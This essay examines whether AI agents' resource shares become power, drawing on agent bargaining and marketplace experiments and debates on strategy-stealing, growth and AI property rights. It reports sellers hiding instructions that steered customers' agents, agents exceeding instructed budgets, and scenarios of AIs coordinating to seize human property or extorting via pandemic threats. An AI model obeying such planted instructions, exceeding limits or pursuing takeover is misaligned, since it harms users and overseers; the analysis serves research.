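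The split of the profit depended more on which company made the model than on how capable it was. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The top Qwen model was about as good as its rivals at creating value, but it kept only 27% when selling to them. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger buyer did slightly better. Against the same seller, GPT-5.2 got 37.9% and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise reports that frontier models still show bargaining biases despite their gains in capability.

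The users' instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a deal keeps when agreement takes one more round. In the standard theory of bargaining, when both sides know everything, the side that makes the first offer gets

(1 − *δ*₂) / (1 − *δ*₁ × *δ*₂)

Here *δ*₁ is the first side's discount factor and *δ*₂ is the other side's. If both are 0.9, the first side gets 53%. If *δ*₁ falls to 0.4, the first side gets 16%. Liang and Xu tested values over this range, and patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design could explain.

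A company could therefore gain by telling its agent to act more patient than the company is. But Liang and Xu told each agent both discount factors, and the agents had no reason to doubt them. In a real market, anyone can instruct an agent to seem patient, so the other side should not simply believe it, and the gain would probably be smaller. Patience also differs from aggressive language, which may be why instructions had a large effect here but little effect in Anthropic's market.

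### When the fastest seller wins

A capable seller gains no advantage if buyers don't compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or contractor that offered everything the customer needed at the lowest price. Businesses' agents answered questions and sent proposals.

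Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Customers' agents chose it 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first of three equally good offers does no harm, but another of their tests suggests that the bias does harm customers when offers differ. When customers' agents received 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one.

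In a market like this, a restaurant would gain more from a faster computer server than from a better cook. Whether control follows competence among sellers therefore depends on how competent the buyers' agents are. The success of fraud depends on this too. Some businesses hid false instructions in their descriptions, telling customers' agents to choose them. These businesses often received all the payments from GPT-4o and two smaller models, but the instructions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

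A market can fix some of this without better models by collecting proposals for a minute and then showing them all at once in random order. Answering in one second instead of thirty would then no longer help.

### The user keeps the money

When Opus got a better price in Anthropic's market, the employee it represented received the money. Claude came closest to owning something when an employee told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5. It chose 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic keeps in its office on Claude's behalf. Claude does not legally own them, because an AI model cannot own property.

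This breaks the loop that made Hayek work, in which a successful program kept its profits and could afford higher bids. Suppose two agents each trade with $1,000, and one earns 10% a month while the other earns 5%. If they keep and reinvest their profits, after three years they will control about $30,900 and $5,800. If the profits go to their users and each agent has a fixed spending limit of $1,000, both will still control $1,000, even though the better agent will have earned its user $3,600 and the other $1,800. A fixed limit has the same effect as the fixed computing budget in *TasteVal*.

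In late 2026, consumer agents have this kind of delegated control. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A Dot can therefore control money that belongs to its user, who can end that control by disconnecting the account.

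Users can restore the link between ability and control by giving successful agents higher spending limits. They will do this reliably only if they can tell which agents are successful, which the employees in Anthropic's market apparently found hard. A company that runs thousands of similar purchases through two models can compare them much more easily than someone who sells one bike, so large companies may be the first to give their best agents substantially more to spend.

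A spending limit also works only if the agent stays within it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the budget was only an instruction to the agent, and Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. OpenAI's o3, the best bargainer, exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, more often than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which did so in 0.4%. When a bank enforces the limit, staying within it no longer depends on the model following instructions, at least as long as the agent can't access another account.

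It may be wise not to tell the agent the full spending limit. In the same experiment, buying agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and their average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price.

Small spending limits can still add up to a lot of money. If ten million people each let a copy of the same model spend $100 a month, the copies will together spend $1 billion a month. No copy can save the money or pool it with the others, but if they all share a habit, such as taking the first offer, much of it would go to the fastest sellers. The company that trains the model could change that habit in every copy at once, so it has more influence over where the money goes than any single agent.

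## Build a model that treats power as a share of resources

Writers who ask whether humans or AI systems will shape the distant future often reduce each side to one number, its share of all resources, and assume that side will shape a similar share of what happens. They do this because nobody can forecast the long run by adding up the spending limits of millions of agents. The simplification leaves out most of what the two sides do, but it turns a vague question into a quantity that people can project and argue about.

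*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses this approach to split the worry that humans will lose almost all their power to AI into two steps. Humanity starts with 100% of the power. Humans must first hand some of it to an AI and be unable to get it back, like someone who invests in a Ponzi scheme. The AI must then increase its share by taking from what humans kept. Without the second step, humans lose only the power they handed over.

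### When shares stay fixed

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. He writes that we might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving human purposes, in expectation. This hope depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money or computing power, can be used for many different ends later.

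The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself.

The assumption covers only flexible influence because humans wouldn't want to copy everything an AI does. If an AI turns its 1% into paper clips, humans have no reason to do the same, but the paper clips don't increase the AI's share either. The strategies that threaten humans are the ones that gain influence, and those are usually worth copying.

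Christiano's example relies on a theorem by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. She considered games in which all players choose an action at the same time and then divide a prize of fixed size. The division may depend on a fact that nobody knows yet. The games are symmetric, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap payoffs. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure at least that fraction of the prize in expectation, provided it knows the other side's policy. A policy lists the probability that a side takes each possible action.

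To prove it, let *m* be the number of players outside the coalition. The coalition has at least *k* − 1 times as many, so it can form *k* − 1 groups of *m* players each, perhaps with a few players left over. Each group draws its actions at random, independently of the others, using the outsiders' probabilities. By symmetry, every group expects the same payoff as the outsiders. That makes *k* equal expected payoffs, which can't add up to more than the whole prize, so the outsiders expect at most 1/*k* of it and the coalition gets the rest.

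In Christiano's example, *k* is 100. One of 100 equal players is an AI, and the other 99 are human. Each has to invest in either solar power or mining. The AI chooses solar power with a probability of 70%, and each human uses the same probability. Whichever industry turns out to be profitable, every human had the same chance as the AI of investing in it, so the AI expects 1% of the prize and the humans together expect 99%. The humans don't need to know why the AI prefers solar power or to coordinate with one another.

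Competence therefore makes no difference to the result. The AI may understand energy markets far better than any human, but its judgement is built into its policy, and anyone who copies the policy gets the benefit. Humans only need to be able to find out what the AI is doing and copy it.

Even that may be difficult. A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Good strategies also depend on circumstances, so a plan to build on one site is no use to someone who owns a different one. The humans would have to copy the AI's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and it isn't obvious how they could learn that from watching the AI.

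The guarantee is also weaker for smaller majorities. Suppose five people each put a dollar into a pot and choose red or blue, and those who chose the rarer colour share the pot equally. Two of the five are allies and choose different colours. If the other three all choose blue, the ally who chose red takes all $5. If two of them choose blue and one chooses red, that person and the ally who chose red get $2.50 each. The allies together then have $2.50, up from $2, and the other three have $2.50, down from $3. The three can't do better than this, even if they see the allies' choices first.

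A coalition with 60% of the players therefore gets only half of the pot. If we subtract each player's one-dollar stake, this is also a symmetric zero-sum game in which the majority loses. With 299 players and 100 colours, 100 allies can hold the other 199 to half of the pot in the same way, although the 199 are almost two thirds of the players. Taylor's theorem guarantees at most half of the pot to a majority just short of two thirds, and these games show that a stronger guarantee is impossible.

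A minority has no guarantee. If everyone picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and the players who picked the most popular number share the prize, a majority can secretly agree on a random number and take at least 99.9% of the prize on average. A side with 49% of the players could therefore end up with almost nothing. Symmetry protects a large majority that can copy its opponents, but it does not by itself make influence proportional to resources.

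### When one side grows faster

Fixed shares are a special case of a model in which resources grow. Call the number by which an actor's resources multiply each year its growth factor, *g*. The odds between two actors, meaning the ratio of their resources, then change like this:

odds after *t* years = starting odds × (*g*₁/*g*₂)^*t*

If humans copy the AI perfectly, both sides have the same growth factor, so the ratio of their growth factors is 1 and the shares never change. If they can't, even a small AI share can become a large one. Suppose an AI starts with 1% and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 5%. The odds start at 1 to 99 and multiply by 1.3/1.05, or about 1.238, each year. The AI overtakes everyone else combined after ln(99)/ln(1.238), or about 21.5, years.

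| Years | AI's share | Everyone else's resources, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 times |
| 10 | 8% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 42% | 2.7 times |
| 30 | 86% | 4.3 times |
| 40 | 98% | 7.0 times |

Everyone else is seven times as rich after 40 years but has almost no share left.

The starting share matters much less than the gap in growth. Starting with only 0.1% would delay the AI in overtaking the rest by about 11 years. If the rest grew by 25% instead of 5%, the AI would need 117 years to overtake them. In this model at least, people who want to stop an AI from becoming dominant therefore gain more from keeping up with its growth than from reducing its starting share.

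Competence enters here through growth, because an abler actor may earn a higher return on what it has. But growth also depends on how much of the return an actor keeps and reinvests. If *R* is the yearly return and *s* the fraction of it that the actor reinvests, then

*g* = 1 + *s* × *R*

If an investor earns 10% a year and spends half of it, their wealth grows by 5% a year. Someone who earns 6% and reinvests everything will eventually be richer, for much the same reason that Blume and Easley's patient trader outlasted the accurate one. If users withdrew half of the AI's 30% return, it would need about 50 years instead of 21.5 to overtake everyone else. If they withdrew five sixths, its wealth would grow by 5% like everyone else's, and its share would stay at 1%. The agents that traded for Anthropic's employees kept nothing, so *s* was 0 and more skill could not have increased what they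 controlled. Two people who agree about how able an AI is can still predict shares of 1% and 98% if they disagree about who keeps the profits.

### Who would own a fully automated economy

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) applies this reasoning to people's wealth. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, because hammers are worth less when there aren't enough hands to use them. This limited the inequality that saving alone could produce.

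Full automation would remove that limit, because robots could use the hammers and build more robots. Almost all income would then come from owning capital, and whoever reinvested most would pull further ahead every year. Ownership would already be very unequal at the start. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%. Many people's main asset is a house, which would contribute nothing to an automated economy.

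Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. The highest figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation it might settle at around 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Since saving rates and returns differ, they expect it to keep rising unless governments redistribute. Wealth would concentrate among people who start out rich, save almost everything, take risks roughly in line with the Kelly criterion, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this way.

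Investing talent is not on the list because Trammell and Patel expect AI systems to do the investing, so people with the same budget for advice could buy advice of the same quality. Private knowledge might help some investors early on, and the rich might do better because they can spend more on advice, but a person's own judgement would hardly matter. The same thing happened with Chang and colleagues' cloned agents, where ability that everybody could rent gave no advantage. Poor countries would also stop catching up. They have grown quickly by importing machines that make their workers more productive, which would not help once machines no longer needed workers.

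Several economists objected. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but doubts that it will reach 100%. Unless machines can replace humans perfectly at every task, the share reaches 100% only if capital grows without bound, which requires new machines to always earn more than they cost to own. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models make it obsolete. If savers also want 3% for waiting, a new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Once the return drops below that, capital stops growing, perhaps when it receives 70% or 80% of income.

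This is a good objection to the claim that wages will become negligible, but a weaker one to the claim that wealth will become concentrated. Albrecht assumes that all savers are equally patient. If some would accept a 1% return and others want 3%, the patient ones will keep saving after the rest have stopped, and will gradually come to own most of the capital. Ownership can therefore keep concentrating even after the total amount of capital stops growing.

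Albrecht also argues against Trammell and Patel's remedy, a progressive global tax on capital. If savers insist on 3% after tax, a 40% tax means that capital must earn 5% before tax. Firms then use less capital and workers become less productive, so wages fall and workers end up paying the tax. Another economist, Tom Holden, proposed taxing consumption instead, which need not discourage saving. Trammell and Patel reply that a flat consumption tax would let ownership keep concentrating. Holden's proposal makes sense if the aim is for everyone to live well, but it does little about control, because a person who never spends her fortune still decides what her factories make.

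Patel returned to the subject in 2026, when he hosted a debate between Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Trammell argued that people who never feel they have enough capital will save more than others and end up with most of the wealth. Imas replied that once most people have enough, returns will fall and the rich will spend more. He pointed out that past tycoons built libraries because they wanted admiration as well as money. Trammell thought that people who want to accumulate without limit already exist, and have failed to take over only because they die and their heirs or foundations spend the money. Patel suggested that longer lives, or trusts designed to keep accumulating, could prevent this, and that a couple of such agents would then be enough to dominate the economy.

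The formula supports Trammell and Patel on the direction of change, but the speed depends on the return on capital, as Imas pointed out. Suppose someone with 0.1% of all wealth reinvests all their returns while everyone else reinvests half. That person would need about 150 years to own half of all wealth if capital returns 10% a year, but only 24 years if it returns 100%.

Many readers found it strange to assume that humans would own the capital. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises by basic mathematics but thinks the premises are unlikely. If the law lets AI systems own property, he argues, they will end up with all the capital, because the best returns will go to the AIs that pursue them. If it doesn't, he doubts that humans will stay in control long enough to enforce their claims.

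Korinek and Lockwood (2026) model a future in which autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources, and treat taxing them as a harvesting problem. Catching fewer fish this year leaves more to breed, and taxing the systems lightly now similarly lets humans collect more later. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future. But the AI's share also grows while humans wait. In the example of the AI that grows by 30% a year while the rest grow by 5%, humans would have to take about 19% of its resources every year to keep its share constant. They could postpone this only while they remained strong enough to collect.

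### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Countries whose economies grow at the same percentage rate keep the same shares of world output. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do both mental and physical work, could cause this. A country could use its output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output, and so on. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

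In his simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If it starts with output *Y*₀, then after *t* years it has

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *k* is a constant. Suppose two countries that don't trade start with 60 and 40 units, and *k* is 0.001, so they grow by 6% and 4% a year at first. After 10 years they have 150 and 67. After 16 years they have 1,500 and 111, and the larger country's share has risen from 60% to 93%. Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so real growth would have to slow down before then. The larger country does not need better technology or better leaders for any of this. Competence matters only if it helped the country to get its lead or makes *k* larger.

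Trade affects who can outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely work more like a single economy, and their growth depends on their combined size. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it acted alone, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would bring the United States to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, 1 to 3, by eight gives 8 to 3, or a 73% share. Multiplying the share itself by eight would give 200%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

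The most serious problem is that followers can copy the leader. Since about 1950, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, contrary to what the formula implies. AGI might strengthen this tendency. If American AI systems direct German workers in German factories to build robots, the robots will be in Germany. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, and American AI companies would be eager to sell them this service, so the US government would have to stop them. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

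Such a group might worry about splitting again, because if 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. In Acemoglu and his colleagues' model, a ruling coalition is stable only when no such later split would succeed. A single country faces less of this risk, because its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

A lead in growth might still be temporary, since followers can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology, but claiming resources in space could make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. A country that claimed 90% of the solar system while it had 90% of world output would keep that share even after everyone had the same technology.

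One company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of physical capital. Davidson supposes that the company has a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of machinery, and nine months before a rival catches up. Its machinery would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in that time. He initially estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, in which case the company would need nearly nine years, but he later thought faster doubling was more plausible. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. That is a big condition, and Davidson also deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis.

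### When the two sides make a deal

A leading country can benefit from the ability to cut off trade without using it. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still be on course to outgrow the others, so it could threaten to end trade and demand trade terms that let it grow faster. Resource shares then act as bargaining weights, and the result depends on what each side would get without a deal.

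Suppose that two sides can produce *T* together, but would get only *d*₁ and *d*₂ without an agreement. If side 1 has a bargaining weight of *w*₁, between 0 and 1, it gets

*d*₁ + *w*₁ × (*T* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)

This is a weighted form of the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side gets what it could have had without a deal, and the weights determine how they split the gain from cooperating. Suppose the leader and the rest of the world produce a total of 300 with trade, but without it the leader produces 60 and the rest produce 40. If the weights are also split 60/40, the leader gets 60 + 0.6 × 200 = 180, which is 60% of the total, the same share as without trade. With equal weights it gets 160, or 53%. If it bargains well enough to have a weight of 0.75, it gets 210, or 70%.

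In this version, competence affects the outcome through bargaining. A skilled negotiator can increase its weight, find an agreement that others have missed, or prepare a better fallback before talks begin. But the weights need not equal resource shares, just as a political party's influence need not equal its share of the votes. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, more capable models created more joint profit, but patience affected how the two sides split it far more than capability did.

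Deals can also give a weak side a much larger share of what it wants than its share of resources. Suppose humans own 90% of the earth and 90% of some distant galaxies, and an AI owns the remaining 10% of each. The AI cares only about galaxies, while humans value each percent of the earth nine times as much as a percent of the galaxies. The AI could sell its 10% of the earth for 40% of the galaxies. It would then own half of the only thing it cares about, having started with a tenth of the resources. Humans would also gain, since they would give up 40 units of value in galaxies and receive 90 in land.

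Both sides gain because they want different things. If each cared only about having a larger share than the other, every gain for one would be a loss for the other, and they would have no reason to trade. A country determined to outgrow its rivals might therefore refuse a deal that would make everybody richer.

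## Test the model's assumptions before relying on it

Christiano doesn't think the strategy-stealing assumption is true. His essay lists eleven ways it could fail, then concludes that it is still a good enough approximation to reason with, provided one then examines the failures. Some readers found the list more convincing than the conclusion, and one would have concluded instead that the assumption is more or less totally false.

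They disagree partly about what the assumption is for. Christiano uses it to set an easier target for AI safety. If it roughly holds, nobody has to build an AI that brings about a good future by itself, only one that lets its owners compete as well as an unaligned AI could. He also thinks a real majority could do better than copying a dangerous minority, because it could stop that minority. Predicting that an actor with 10% of resources will end up with 10% of the influence requires much more. At least seven assumptions have to hold, and most of the failures Christiano lists are ways one of them could be false.

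### Different resources add up to one total

To calculate an actor's share of resources, a forecaster has to convert its land, chips, money and soldiers into one number. Even market prices are unreliable for this when trade stops, because many resources are useless without others that the actor can no longer buy.

Suppose running a unit of computing takes one batch of chips and one batch of electricity, and both cost the same. One large company has 10 batches of chips and 1 of electricity, another has 1 of chips and 10 of electricity, and a smaller company has 3 of each. By value, the two large companies own 39% each and the small one owns 21%. If they trade, they can run 14 units in total, and these shares are a fair guide to how much of that computing each company gets. If they can't trade, each large company can run only one unit while the small one runs three, which is 60% of the total.

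Who is stronger can also depend on where the contest takes place. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness has a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and there may be loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If analysts found such a loop among real countries or companies, they could not rank its members by a single total.

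Christiano's own example is a parliament with obscure rules, where some members can advance their cause through manoeuvres that others can't copy. He thinks a large group might get round this by keeping the option of setting up a different parliament, though he isn't sure that would be enough. Treating resources as a single total is also easier to defend over longer periods, because given ten years, the company with too many chips can sell some and build power stations. Resource shares should therefore work better for forecasts over decades than for a crisis of a few weeks.

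### Holders keep what they own

Humans own nearly everything now. A forecast that they will keep most of it assumes that somebody will still enforce their property rights when AI systems do most of the work, and perhaps most of the policing.

Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AI systems could have good reasons to respect property even if they don't care about people. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paper clips as possible. If it steals, it risks being deactivated and ending up with fewer paper clips. If the law lets it own things, it can earn money and buy them openly. An AI without rights has much less to lose by breaking the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein describe the current legal situation as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying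 the other, although the conflict would badly harm both. They think that letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue would allow many small trades, which would be worth more than a war.

Trade protects people only while they have something to sell. *The case for AI property rights* extends the argument to people who do no useful work and live off what they own. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and they would easily win a civil war. According to the essay, they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and investment would collapse. AIs that robbed humans would likewise have to worry that some of them would be robbed next.

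Steven Byrnes replied to Barnett that the law has to draw a line somewhere, and an AI that wants something beyond it will look for ways to get it. He also thinks that AIs that don't care about people could all gain by agreeing to kill them and take their property. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* similarly argues that AIs could coordinate with one another and leave humans out. Rules that protect AIs from each other might then not protect humans.

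A simple calculation shows what has to be true for either side to be right. Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs took everything and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each one's wealth would be multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose the damage to trust then cost each of them a fraction *x* of its new wealth, through lost investment or later seizures. They would still gain if

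(1 − *x*) / (1 − *h*) > 1

which means that *x* is smaller than *h*. While humans own half of everything, the prospect of losing 40% would not deter the AIs. Once humans own only 1%, a loss of 2% would be enough. Human property is therefore most at risk while people still own a great deal but can no longer defend it. The risk that the seizure fails would protect people further. An agreement among AIs to spare one another would do the opposite, by making *x* small.

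*The case for AI property rights* concedes that its argument fails if a single AI becomes dominant, or if AIs become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rules. It also finds that conquerors took most when they suddenly met a much weaker society with which they shared no law. British settlers killed many of the Tasmanians in a short war and removed the rest to a penal colony. In India, the British did not confiscate everything, and some old royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Human owners would be safer if many different AIs joined existing companies gradually.

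Both sides cite the history of the European aristocracy. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett observes that landowners lost their dominance during the industrial revolution, yet many prospered by investing in industry. An objection printed with *Give AIs a stake in the future* uses the same history to argue that a group that loses its economic power rarely keeps its political power. Both claims can be true, because an aristocrat could keep his estate and grow richer while other people gained most of the political power. But a state that people no longer control may eventually change the laws that protect their property.

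According to a reply to Barnett's later essay, AIs might not catch up as the industrial classes did. Those classes grew rich on their earnings, whereas competition from new AI systems would probably keep an AI's wages down to what it costs to run. In that case humans, who start with all the wealth, could keep a large share for a long time. An early sign that humans were losing this protection would be courts or governments doing less to defend the property of owners who no longer work, vote in large numbers or pay much tax.

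### Every side can use the same strategies

To use the same strategies as an unaligned AI, humans need capable AI systems that serve them. Christiano considers this requirement the most important place where his assumption is likely to fail. If every very intelligent AI wanted to fill the universe with paper clips, building one would be an excellent plan for someone who wanted paper clips but a terrible one for everyone else.

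In comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai expected difficulties even with an AI that tries to help, because an AI that respects its user's wishes will also go along with the user's mistakes. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The human player may notice that the program is getting better positions, but he can fix this only by letting another program choose all his moves. Christiano replied that a helpful AI would use methods as good as its rival's to work out which resources are worth having, so it would not need to watch and imitate the rival. It would pursue those resources because its user wants to remain influential. Wei Dai doubted that an AI could do this and still be easy for its user to correct. If he is right, people can keep up only by handing over most of their decisions.

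Copying a strategy can also come too late. A duellist who learns that the best strategy is to shoot first can't use it if he has already been hit. Strictly, the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy was available from the start. But people who don't know that a hostile AI exists have no reason to look for such a strategy.

Developers can measure part of the handicap. They could give two versions of a system the same computing budget, train only one of them to defer to its user, and compare what they earn. They could then use the growth formula to calculate how much the difference matters. Suppose an unaligned AI starts with 1% of resources, the systems that serve humans earn 20% a year, and both sides reinvest everything. The unaligned AI would need about 550 years to overtake the humans if it earned 21% a year, but only 57 if it earned 30%. Christiano's approximation is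 therefore quite good when the handicap is small, but a large handicap would make it bad within a lifetime.

Even if everybody had perfectly obedient AI, some values might compete better than others. Carlsmith suggests that people might be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie or steal, have fragile bodies to protect, or stop to think about whether their plans are right. Christiano adds that a simple ideology might be easier to spread than a subtle one.

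Carlsmith's hardest case is what he calls locust-like values, held by agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy's resources lets a colonist reach the next galaxy 1% sooner. An agent that wants paper clips would prefer to keep the galaxy, and would gladly agree with its rivals that nobody should burn any. A locust would refuse, because it wants to burn resources. If both set out together for the same unclaimed galaxies, a locust that is only 1% faster gets all of them, because it reaches each one first.

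How much this matters depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space, since a slower colonist may still be able to hold what it has. One commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence is easier at about 80%, and concludes that leaving locusts alone would lose roughly a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people feel able to judge which is easier. He thinks the best futures would require a lot of control over locust-like agents, such as forbidding people to create them or limiting their growth. He also finds such control frightening, because an authority with the power to impose it could become tyrannical or stop all progress.

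### A united side gains nothing from its unity

In Taylor's theorem, a large majority can secure its share without organizing, as long as each part copies the other side. In practice, a united group can avoid quarrels and duplicated work. Christiano worries that AIs with explicit goals could easily agree on a compromise and pursue it together. Most people don't know exactly what they want in the long run, so they would have to govern a common pool of resources and decide later how to use it, which is harder.

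Wasted effort alone may not be a disaster for a group that holds a large majority of resources. Suppose humans have 90 units of resources to an AI's 10 but waste a third of theirs on disagreements. They still have 60 useful units, or 86% of the useful total. They would have to waste eight ninths of their resources to fall to the AI's level. Waste that recurs every year is more dangerous because it lowers growth, and the effect compounds. In a vote or a war, the majority can also lose everything at once if it fails to act together.

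Byrnes expects very competent AIs to solve such problems among themselves. *The case for AI property rights* gives several reasons for doubt. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree if one of them can't prove how strong it is without giving away an advantage, or can't bind itself to keep its word. AIs might show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them. They might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party could hide a back door in it. Better-organized actors also don't always rob worse-organized ones. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people, yet a man selling ice cream on a beach has nothing to fear from it. But Amazon and the ice cream seller are subject to the same courts, and it's uncertain whether such courts would survive.

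Researchers could test this assumption by letting AI agents from several companies bargain over a prize with human players, under rules that allow any majority to exclude the rest. If the agents reached and kept agreements with one another much more often than people did in the same position, agents and people with equal resources would not have equal influence.

### Threats and recklessness don't pay

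A majority can't copy every minority strategy. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of the agents want one thing and 1% want another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of the resources. The majority gains nothing by making the same threat, since it already has almost everything and would lose it by carrying out the threat.

If the majority refuses and the minority carries out its threat with probability *q*, the majority can expect 99 × (1 − *q*) of 100 units. If it gives in, it gets 50. If the majority will face only one such threat, it should give in whenever *q* is above about 49%. But Byrnes points out that, after the majority gives in, the same AI or another one could make a far larger demand five minutes later.

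Barnett, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, argues that rational parties with different goals can usually strike a bargain that leaves both better off than fighting. Byrnes responds with the example of an AI that could double its wealth if a pandemic killed the people it does business with, and that would have a 40% chance of being caught if it started one. Both sides would be better off if the people paid the AI not to start a pandemic, but that is extortion. And if the AI can start a pandemic secretly but can't safely threaten one in public, there may be no bargaining at all.

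Humans are easy to threaten because they need food, air and functioning ecosystems. If an AI serves a particular person, someone can also attack it by changing what that person wants. Christiano notes that people could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but many would find that too restrictive. Machines are vulnerable too because they depend on complicated infrastructure, so fragility could sometimes give humans an advantage.

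Reckless actors have another advantage, which is that they can get ahead by using technology that cautious groups avoid because it might destroy the world. Christiano isn't very worried about this, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. When Wei Dai pointed out that some people might want to kill everyone, Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage too.

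A test of this assumption should compare the resources needed to do catastrophic damage with those needed to prevent it. If a group with 1% of resources can make a credible threat that the other 99% can't block, its share hardly matters. A majority that can detect such groups early and stop them is in a much better position, which is why Christiano thinks the majority isn't limited to copying.

### Everyone saves equally for the long run

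People spend most of what they have on living, while an AI might spend everything on gaining influence over the future. Christiano gives an example in which AI controls 1% of resources and uses all of it for this purpose, while humans control 99% and use a tenth. The AI's share of the spending on the future is then

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

He regards this as a one-time advantage, because the 9.9 units that humans set aside can grow as fast as the AI's one unit, so the shares need not change again. Wei Dai was more worried. He argued that people could lose much of what they value even from a one-time loss, if they would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the distant future.

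The advantage is one-time only if people reinvest all their returns. Suppose both sides earn 10% a year, but humans spend half of the returns on their 9.9 units while the AI reinvests all of its own. The AI's odds then improve by a factor of 1.10/1.05 every year, and its fund overtakes the humans' after about 49 years. One could test the assumption by checking whether foundations, pension funds and governments reinvest what they set aside for the long run or keep drawing on it.

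Christiano thinks most human spending is compatible with defence and with gaining resources, so he doesn't expect the difference to be large, though he isn't confident. A majority could also tax heavy savers, so this assumption is easier to defend where people can act together.

### Those who manage resources serve their owners

Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. Similarly, human labour could become uncompetitive while human values still direct what AI systems do. Counting an owner's wealth as influence assumes that this arrangement works.

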